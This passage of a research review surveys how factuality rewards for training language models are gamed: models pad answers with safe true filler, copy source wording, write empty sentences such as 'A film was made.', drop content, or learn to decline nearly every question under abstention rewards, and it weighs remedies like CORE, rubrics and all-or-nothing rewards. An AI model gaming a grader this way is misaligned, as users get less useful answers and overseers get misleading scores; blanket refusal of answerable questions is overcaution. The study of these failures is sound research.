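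| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
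| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, but GPT-4o chose them less often than the untrained model's answers. Adding the detail term improved both factual scores again but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but increasing the weight on detail tenfold pushed it below 50% again.

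### What the win rate measures

Padding would produce this pattern, but so could other changes, because the win rate reflects more than relevance. GPT-4o judged which answer followed the user's instructions better, and accuracy seems to be a small part of that judgment. In the same paper, GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to those of its non-reasoning counterpart 68% of the time, although QwQ-32B's precision was 13 points lower.

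A model can also have a low win rate without adding many claims. Chen and colleagues trained another model on pairs of answers to prefer the more precise one. Its answers had only about two more supported claims than the untrained model's, yet its win rate was 37.8%. GPT-4o may have judged its answers worse because the model had learned to leave out specific details. Chen and colleagues didn't count irrelevant claims, and because of the cost, they didn't have people check the answers.

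The relevance term has the same limitation. The judge during training was the untrained base model, which wrote its own answer to the question and then decided whether the trained model's answer was better. Its instructions were to pick the answer that "better follows the user's instructions and provides a higher-quality answer", to ignore length, and not to check facts. The term therefore rewards answers that a judge prefers to the base model's, and the win rate measures the same thing with a stronger judge. The win rate's recovery to 54.4% shows that training with a small judge also improved the answers by GPT-4o's judgment, but they could have improved in ways unrelated to filler.

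With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, about as much as a quarter-point gain in precision. It would also be surprising if so small a bonus lowered the win rate by almost 7 points. Some of that drop may be chance variation between training runs, since the table gives a single result for each reward. The relevance term is much larger, adding 0.1 when the judge prefers an answer, as much as a ten-point gain in precision.

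Even the model trained with the relevance term wrote safe content, in the form of repeated facts and generic remarks. Chen and colleagues print its answer to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" next to the untrained model's. The untrained model gave a wrong founding date, a wrong founder and a made-up number of emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's address, but it gave both the address and the founding year twice and filled space with phrases like "a broad spectrum of medical specialties". A relevance filter would keep all of this because it is about the hospital.

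### Answers about the wrong subject

Amatya and colleagues counted filler directly. They applied five training methods to the same base model that Chen and colleagues used. Two of the methods, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from answers that a grader has already sorted by factuality. Two others, KnowRL and FAITH, reward short answers to quiz-like questions and give credit for declining to answer. The fifth uses Chen and colleagues' reward.

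In their first run with that reward, which left out the relevance term, the model answered some requests for biographies by describing something else:

| Requested person | What the answer mostly described | Precision term |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of the two names | 0.75 |
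| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

All five answers included a statement that the model had little or no information about the person, as did the answer about Leon Wildes. This fits the earlier calculation that padding helps most on questions the model answers least accurately.

A biography with that run's average counts, 10.5 supported claims out of 25.6, would have scored about 0.39. The full 0.1 for relevance would have raised that to only 0.49, well below every answer in the table. A relevance term of this size can't remove the scoring advantage of answers like those in the table.

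Across all the biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims, both in this run and in the rerun that included the relevance term, so the scoring rewards padding. But determining whether the model learned to pad requires comparing it with the same model before training.

### The untrained model pads too

The table uses Amatya and colleagues' results to show what share of each model's supported claims the relevance filter removed and how many points of precision the model lost as a result. It leaves out FAITH, whose answers contained almost no claims. The shares are estimates from rounded averages.

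| Model | Biographies: claims removed | Biographies: precision lost | Other requests: claims removed | Other requests: precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 7 | 20% | 13 |
| FLAME | 8% | 4 | 20% | 12 |
| FactAlign | 11% | 6 | 20% | 11 |
| KnowRL | 12% | 4 | 19% | 11 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 11% | 4 | 25% | 15 |

The untrained model produced about as much filler as the trained ones. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across methods that gave long answers. On other requests, that model had the most filler, at 25% of supported claims compared with 20% for the untrained model. This is the only sign of learned padding in the table, and it is weak because the two models' precision didn't differ significantly after filtering, and the audit described earlier found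 that almost half of the filter's rejections were wrong.

Leaving out the relevance term made no clear difference to the amount of filler either.

This is poor evidence that longer training would be harmless, because the model hardly learned to raise its reward by any means, including padding. Over the 400 training steps of the first run, the average reward stayed between 0.69 and 0.74. The run was short and updated only a small add-on to the model, while Chen and colleagues updated the whole model.

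The drifting answers may also come from an earlier stage. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned their model on data released by Chen and colleagues, who had kept the most precise of ten answers to each question. An answer padded with safe facts had a good chance of being selected. Reinforcement learning then changed precision by only about a point. Nobody has reported how much filler the model wrote after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

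Chen and colleagues trained long enough for padding to develop but didn't count it. Amatya and colleagues did count padding, but in a model that had barely changed.

Rewards based on checklists provide clearer evidence. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares a model rewarded only for covering the points on a rubric with one also rewarded for precision. On medical questions, the first model's answers were 2.1 times as long but covered nearly the same share of the rubric. In one example it wrote a complete reply, signed off with "Stay Well! Qwen", then wrote another reply and signed off again, several times over. The researchers changed the reward and measured the effect on length, so the padding does seem to come from the reward. But this reward counted covered points, and a reward for factual precision may not have the same effect.

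### When saying less is safer

Other factuality rewards make answers shorter. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. Each doubtful claim therefore puts the whole point at risk. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims earns it only 12% of the time. Adding filler that is certain to be true doesn't change the reward, so a model has little reason to do it.

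They trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims in an average answer:

| Model and task | Claims, before → after | Share correct | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, questions about a document | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
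| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen, questions about a document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

In five of the six cases, readers got fewer correct facts than before. On questions about a document, most of the lost claims had been correct. Some of the drop on biographies comes from refusals, which the grader counted as correct answers. Qwen learned to decline about 30% of biography requests and MiMo about 20%.

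Answers can get shorter without losing much correct information. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also describes an all-or-nothing reward, under which biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped errors.

A reward for declining can push a model further, until it declines nearly every question. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which beats declining only if p is above 2/3. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model declined 97% to 100% of questions by the end. Refusals stayed near 0.2% in a fifth run, which had the same incentive but used the original paper's settings and started from a fine-tuned model.

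The released version of KnowRL declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, compared with 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excludes refusals.

FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to 3. They had the highest precision of any method before filtering, at 37%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims. They were already 3 words long after fine-tuning on short quiz answers, so the reward wasn't the main cause of the shortening.

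### Dropping doubtful claims or adding safe ones

A model can raise its precision by dropping false claims or by adding safe ones. With Chen and colleagues' precision term, an answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 scores 5/11, or 0.45. Dropping three of the unsupported claims raises the score to 5/8, and adding five safe claims raises it to 10/16, both of which equal 0.625. Dropping the right claims requires the model to recognize which ones are doubtful, while padding only requires some common facts that the grader will accept. The incentive to pad should therefore be strongest when the grader accepts filler and the model can't tell its true claims from its false ones.

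Under plain precision, S / T, an answer with a single correct claim earns the maximum score. Under S / (T + 1), one correct claim earns 0.50, nine earn 0.90 and 29 earn 0.97. The second formula therefore discourages one-sentence answers but has almost no effect beyond about 20 claims. This may explain an apparent contradiction in Chen and colleagues' paper. They warn that a reward for factuality alone leads to much shorter answers, but their model trained on precision alone gave more supported claims than before, 30.0 compared with 23.5. It also gave fewer than half as many unsupported claims, so it seems to have both dropped doubtful claims and added safe ones.

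Training on pairs of answers favors brevity for a different reason. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to be brief instead of accurate. Chen and colleagues prevented this by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

### Copying and empty sentences

When a model answers from supplied documents, the safest content is the documents' own wording. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of their sentences that an automatic checker found supported by the supplied passages. Before training, on one set of questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words, but only 4.2% of those it had largely copied. Human labels on another dataset showed a larger relative gap, 12.2% compared with 1.9%.

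If s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that the checker accepts, s_c the share of copied ones and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied, then

reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With these figures, a model that switched from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its reward from 0.847 to 0.958 without becoming more reliable at writing any given sentence.

Pham and colleagues then trained the model on this reward, alone and with two common safeguards. The last column shows how often an answer contained the short correct answers to the question.

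| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each penalty stopped one shortcut and encouraged another. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the reward alone, learned a simpler shortcut. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which anyone could write after reading only the question. These sentences earned a reward of 99.8%, but only 0.5% of the answers contained the correct information.

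Unlike the studies of filler, this one compares the same models before and after enough training to change them, so it establishes that models learn to exploit safe content. But the models used safe content to replace useful content and write less, and answers did not get longer in any of these runs.

The training method itself can spread filler. GRPO, which compares several answers to one question, strengthens or weakens all sentences in an answer together, so a useless sentence in a good answer becomes more likely even if it contributed nothing to the reward. Pham and colleagues examined the sentences that GRPO would have strengthened or weakened in the untrained models' answers. It would have strengthened 75.5% of the supported sentences with real content, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. Chen and colleagues' training also scores whole answers, so filler could persist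 there too.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need exact quotations. But they also cite a 2023 study of AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations contained more text copied from their sources, and people found them less useful.

### Stock phrases

Some checkers give credit for sentences that state no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. They searched the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs, such as "document discusses", and added phrases built from them to other summaries. For most measures based on specially trained models, this raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error. In a hand-picked example, such a phrase raised one measure's score for a claim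 about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised the score just as much.

The exception was GPT-4o-mini with a written prompt, whose scores barely changed. It also sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A judge like this might also accept familiar filler that the evidence doesn't mention.

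Ramprasad and Wallace added the phrases themselves and trained no model, so their results show only that checkers can be fooled this way. Pham and colleagues' Llama model did exploit a similar weakness, in a checker from the same family as one that the phrases had fooled.

Graders that split answers into claims should be harder to fool this way, because a phrase like "the document discusses" contains nothing to check. They still make related mistakes. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore treated bare song titles in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith as supported claims. In another biography, it gave credit twice for the statement that the subject was a community leader.

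### Length bias in training from human preferences

Developers knew about padding before they trained models on factuality scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for training a chatbot. People tended to choose longer answers, so the reward models learned to give longer answers higher scores. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and still obtained most of the improvement, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026).

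GPT-4 also preferred longer answers when it acted as a judge. Correcting the AlpacaEval benchmark for length raised its correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. If GPT-4o shares this preference, Chen and colleagues' results are more convincing. Their last model wrote about 61 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the untrained model, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often.

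The original version of GRPO has its own length bias. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that it "artificially increases response length", especially for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' corrected version, so this bias probably doesn't explain their longer answers.

Reward models still have a length bias, but it no longer always favors long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on pairs of solutions to school math problems, one correct and one incorrect. The oldest model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one but only 50% of the time when it was the concise one. The four newer models picked the correct solution 75% to 85% of the time when it was concise and 56% to 71% of the time when it was wordy.

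## Which rewards make padding unprofitable, and at what cost?

Padding raises a score when every true claim counts equally. Researchers have tried ignoring obvious and repeated claims, rewarding only the facts on a checklist, and giving no credit for additional true claims. Others have the model drop claims it is unsure about. These changes also affect who decides what is relevant, and under some of them, nobody makes that decision.

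### Ignoring obvious and repeated claims

Even a weak model can achieve high factual precision by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one version of a model to write obvious statements, such as "Song Kang has a name", and another to reword a single fact many times. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82% precision on biographies by writing obvious statements. Mistral-7B, a much stronger model, scored 54% with ordinary biographies.

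Their remedy, also called CORE, selects claims after extraction and before the search for evidence. It starts from a short list of facts that are true of almost anyone. For biographies the researchers wrote nine, including that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another then estimates how likely each claim is, given those facts:

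weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

A claim that one would expect of anybody has a weight near zero, and a specific claim has a high weight. CORE picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, and discards claims that follow from the obvious facts. With invented probabilities for Leon Wildes:

| Claim | Probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
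| Wildes existed | 0.99 | 0.01 | Dropped as obvious |
| Wildes was a lawyer | 0.05 | 3.0 | Dropped, because the next claim implies it |
| Wildes was an immigration lawyer | 0.01 | 4.6 | Kept |
| Wildes represented John Lennon | 0.001 | 6.9 | Kept |
| Lennon was a client of Wildes | 0.001 | 6.9 | Dropped as a repetition |
| U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services handles citizenship applications | 0.5 | 0.7 | Kept |

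The weights only determine which claims to keep. Each remaining claim counts equally toward precision, so the last claim in the table counts as much as the Lennon case. CORE removes obvious and repeated claims, but not the kind of filler that Chen and colleagues saw in the answer about Wildes. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional step for that filler, in which a language model judges whether the sentence containing the claim is relevant and sets the claim's weight to zero if the sentence isn't. This step is another relevance filter and has the errors described earlier.

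Against the padding it targets, CORE works well. The table shows precision on biographies, with FActScore as the underlying grader.

| Answers | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then appended empty sentences. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences raised the falsified biographies' ordinary precision above that of the originals. With CORE, the falsified versions never scored higher than the originals.

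CORE also lowered the precision of ordinary answers, by 0.4 to 6 points in most tests but by 12 points on medical questions. Some of that drop may be justified, since ordinary answers also contain repetitions. The researchers judged CORE by how scores changed and didn't have people check which claims it removed, so it isn't clear how many useful medical facts it discarded.

CORE was tested as a measure, not as a training reward. A model trained with it would gain nothing from saying that Wildes existed, but it could learn to state the safest facts that CORE still counts, such as his nationality.

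### Rewarding only the facts on a list

A rubric lists what an answer should contain. It descends from the nugget lists that NIST's assessors wrote for TREC. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of required and optional points for every question. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merged the two lists into one list of at most 25 points. If either model had marked a point as required, the merged list did too.

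If an answer covers r of R required points and o of O optional ones, its coverage is

- 0.8 × r/R if any required point is missing,
- 0.8 + 0.2 × o/O if all the required points are there (or just 0.8 if the list has no optional points).

Suppose a rubric for Wildes has four required points and two optional ones. An answer with three required points and both optional ones scores 0.60, because optional points don't count until the answer includes all the required ones. An answer with all four required points and one optional one scores 0.90. Adding ten statements about immigration agencies would neither raise nor lower either score.

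Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. The truth reward is 0 if any sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and 1 otherwise. The mixed reward weights this term at 0.5, coverage at 0.4, and a comparison with the untrained model's answer at 0.1. The comparison is similar to Chen and colleagues' relevance term. The averages cover four sets of questions. The last column excludes one of them, biographies written without source documents.

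| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Coverage on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.48 |
| Truth only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.43 |
| Truth, detail and comparison | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.55 |
| Truth and coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.63 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.65 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.71 |

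Rewarding truth alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage. Rewarding coverage alone increased coverage but cut the share of fully supported answers to less than one in ten. A reward that combined the two improved both measures over the untrained model.

The last column changes the size of these effects. On biographies without documents, coverage fell from 0.39 to between 0.04 and 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. That drop is hard to attribute to any particular reward, and the untrained model's 0.39 may be an anomaly, since the other model in the study scored only 0.05 there before training. Without that set, rewarding truth alone lowers coverage by about 0.05 instead of 0.125, and the mixed reward raises it by 0.17 instead of 0.04.

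The drawback of rewarding truth alone was clearer in a second model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason. Its share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163 and the number of factual sentences fell from 19 to 9. In early runs, its answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. With the mixed reward, 38% of its answers were fully supported and coverage rose to 0.461.

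The mixed reward preserves more content because it gives credit for coverage, whereas adding a doubtful claim can never raise a reward based on truth alone. Under the mixed reward, covering one of five required points adds 0.4 × 0.8/5 = 0.064. If a false claim earns no coverage credit and the rest of the answer has a 27% chance of being fully supported, adding the claim raises the expected reward when it is more than 68% likely to be true. When the rest has an 80% chance, the threshold is 86%.

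Filler that is supported but off topic changes neither the truth term nor the coverage term, so only the comparison could discourage it. On the three sets with plausible coverage figures, the mixed reward increased coverage by 35% but the number of factual sentences by 69%. Some of the extra sentences probably explain listed points, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how many were off topic.

No one outside the system checked what the rubrics contain. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS helped write the rubrics and scored how well the answers covered them, so higher coverage partly means that the answers more closely match those models' criteria for relevance. The gain was much smaller on CL-bench, a separate test with its own checklists. The Qwen model solved 12.6% of the tasks before training, 13.6% after training on the mixed reward, 15.9% after training on coverage alone and 9.0% after training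 on truth alone.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Training on a rubric can make answers worse even if the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics using their stronger judge. Three leading models then preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without them.

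On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Relevance also fell. The drop in correctness fits what Wang and colleagues found when they rewarded coverage alone. Adding a truth term to the reward addresses the loss of correctness, but not the loss of conciseness or relevance.

The likely cause is the imbalance in the rubrics mentioned earlier. When a language model sorted 12,956 rubric items, 90.2% of the weight fell on items that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% fell on items that required a judge to verify a statement or confirm that something was absent. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The imbalance was milder on HealthBench, a medical test with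 rubrics written by physicians, where 76% of the weight was on presence and 22.5% on absence. The changes happened together, but these figures don't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing that by changing the weights.

They also suggest adding criteria that penalize bad content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists such criteria as partial remedies, along with rubrics that change during training. A yes-or-no criterion has a limited effect on padding, though. If "contains no off-topic material" carries 10% of the weight, a response loses that 10% for its first off-topic sentence and nothing more for later ones. A penalty for each off-topic claim, as in a grader that counts rejected claims as failures, has no such limit.

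Better judges help somewhat. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Stopping earlier can help too. Under the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. But in all four training runs, judges that saw no rubric still usually preferred the original model's answers.

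How rubrics are written also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writer had one. They also report that a checklist judge trained better models than specialized reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test of judges. The evidence therefore favors rubrics that also list what to leave out over a return to a single quality score.

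### Rewards that one error can reduce to zero

An all-or-nothing reward removes the benefit of diluting errors with true statements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives an answer 1 point if a judging model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web documents, and 0 if it finds any. The model judges the whole answer instead of separate claims. Claims missing from the documents don't lower the score, so the note about Wildes's Beatles records would pass.

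The following table applies this rule to the invented biography from the first section and to a list of true facts about immigration law.

| Answer | Factual precision | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 100% | 1 |
| Full biography, with four contradicted claims | 50% | 0 |
| Full biography plus ten true off-topic claims | 75% | 0 |
| Ten true off-topic claims and nothing else | 100% | 1 |

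As with the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, adding true filler can't raise the score, and each added claim carries a small risk of being contradicted.

However, *replacing* a doubtful claim with filler still raises the expected reward, as does deleting the claim. The last row of the table shows the extreme case. The reward doesn't require the answer to address the question. The only protection is the penalty for drifting from the original model, which preserves that model's tendency to stay on topic and give detail. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

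Usefulness held up well with a suitable penalty. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the average share of incorrect claims on two sets of long-form questions. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers to everyday requests, here with a correction for length.

| Reward | Error rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
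| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The model trained on VeriScore tended to write superficial, general statements. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, training on VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3 points instead of 12, while training with the all-or-nothing reward raised it by 1.

In the variation that comes closest to isolating padding, the researchers rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, instead of requiring no contradictions at all. The model responded with true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Both versions check for contradictions, so partial credit seems to be what leads to padding. But the all-or-nothing version also scores the answer as a whole, so partial credit isn't the only difference between them.

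Another reason for caution about the AlpacaEval results is that the researchers stopped training if any usefulness score fell by more than 10%, which by itself helps keep usefulness stable. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score still fell by 23%, so the rule apparently didn't protect both models equally.

A later comparison found no clear winner. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with each reward and measured F1@K, averaged over five tests:

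| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models much, and both helped Llama. But F1@K gives filler full credit and penalizes short answers, so it can't show whether the all-or-nothing reward made answers more relevant.

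A grader also doesn't need to check an entire answer if another model can find the most likely error. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic model predicts which claim is most likely to be wrong, and a grader checks only that claim. If the claim passes, the writing model earns the point; otherwise the critic does. Padding a biography with true filler doesn't help the writing model, because the critic can still pick the doubtful claim.

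In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B, the average number of wrong facts fell from 12.1 to 4.8 and the number of correct facts rose from 19.6 to 21.6. When the researchers stopped training the critic, precision was about the same, but correct facts fell to 17.8. The writing model had learned to state fewer facts and avoid the errors that the fixed critic looked for. Wu and colleagues fixed the number of sentences in advance, which limited both padding and shortening, so the method's effect on answers of unrestricted length is unknown. No one judges relevance in this method or in the all-or-nothing reward.

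### Leaving out what the model doubts

Other methods train a model to estimate how likely each of its claims is to be true and to leave out the doubtful ones. This does little against padding, because the model has good reason to be sure of its filler claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims about Wildes and five off-topic claims about immigration law. If the model leaves out four doubtful claims about Wildes, the off-topic share rises from 33% to 45%.

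*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) adds 0.4 to the reward for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for each incorrect one, so a claim is worth adding only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. A claim that is certain to be true adds 0.4 no matter how many claims the answer already contains. To stop the model from earning points with irrelevant facts, Liu and Wang use Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether the answer as a whole is relevant. An answer judged irrelevant gets a reward of −1.

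That penalty deters padding only when the unpadded answer would score above −1. An answer with 9 correct claims out of 10 scores 3.0. Ten true filler claims would raise this to 7.0 if the answer passed the check and lower it to −1 if not, so padding raises the expected score when the chance of passing is above 50%. The invented Wildes biography, with 5 correct claims out of 10, already scores −1. Ten filler claims would raise it to 3.0 if the answer passed and leave it at −1 if not. Any chance of passing therefore makes padding worthwhile, so the incentive is again strongest for the questions that the model answers worst.

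Liu and Wang report that their relevance training improved relevance, but the same small model that had supplied the reward also judged that test. Accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, and recall stayed competitive with the original model's. The filter may also remove specific claims while keeping vaguer ones. In an example prompt about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the model gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the "safer" claim that they killed several. The cutoff of 0.8 used in the experiments would keep only the vaguer claim.

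*Only Say What You Know* labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable and trains the model to build its answer from the reliable steps. Answers by the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter, while their average F1@K rose by 5 to 6 points. Shorter answers leave less room for filler, but the method doesn't check relevance, so a step full of true but irrelevant facts would count as reliable.

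### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Exploit blocked | Exploit left open | Measured cost | Who decides relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore obvious and repeated claims (CORE) | Stating the obvious, repetition | True off-topic facts, unless a relevance check is added | Ordinary precision falls by 0.4–12 points; no test in training | The people who list the obvious facts, and a model that compares claims |
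| Reward rubric coverage alone | Earning credit for unlisted facts | Free filler, false claims | Fully supported answers fall from 21% to 10%; conciseness and relevance fell in another study | Whoever writes the rubric, often language models |
| Mix truth, coverage and a comparison | Earning credit for unlisted facts; some false claims | Supported filler that the comparison misses | 27% of answers fully supported, compared with 41% for truth alone | The models that write the rubric and compare answers |
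| All-or-nothing truth | Diluting errors with true claims | Short, vague or entirely off-topic answers | Little loss of usefulness with a strong enough drift penalty | Nobody; the original model's habits carry over |
| Check the most suspicious claim | Diluting errors with true claims | Safe but useless answers; avoiding what a fixed critic looks for | Fewer correct facts if the critic stops learning | Nobody; the critic looks only for errors |
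| Filter by confidence, with a relevance check | Guessing; padding that fails the check | Padding that passes, especially in poor answers; vagueness | Recall reported as competitive | A small language model, once per answer |
| Filter by confidence alone | Guessing | True filler | Answers 56–63% shorter | Nobody |
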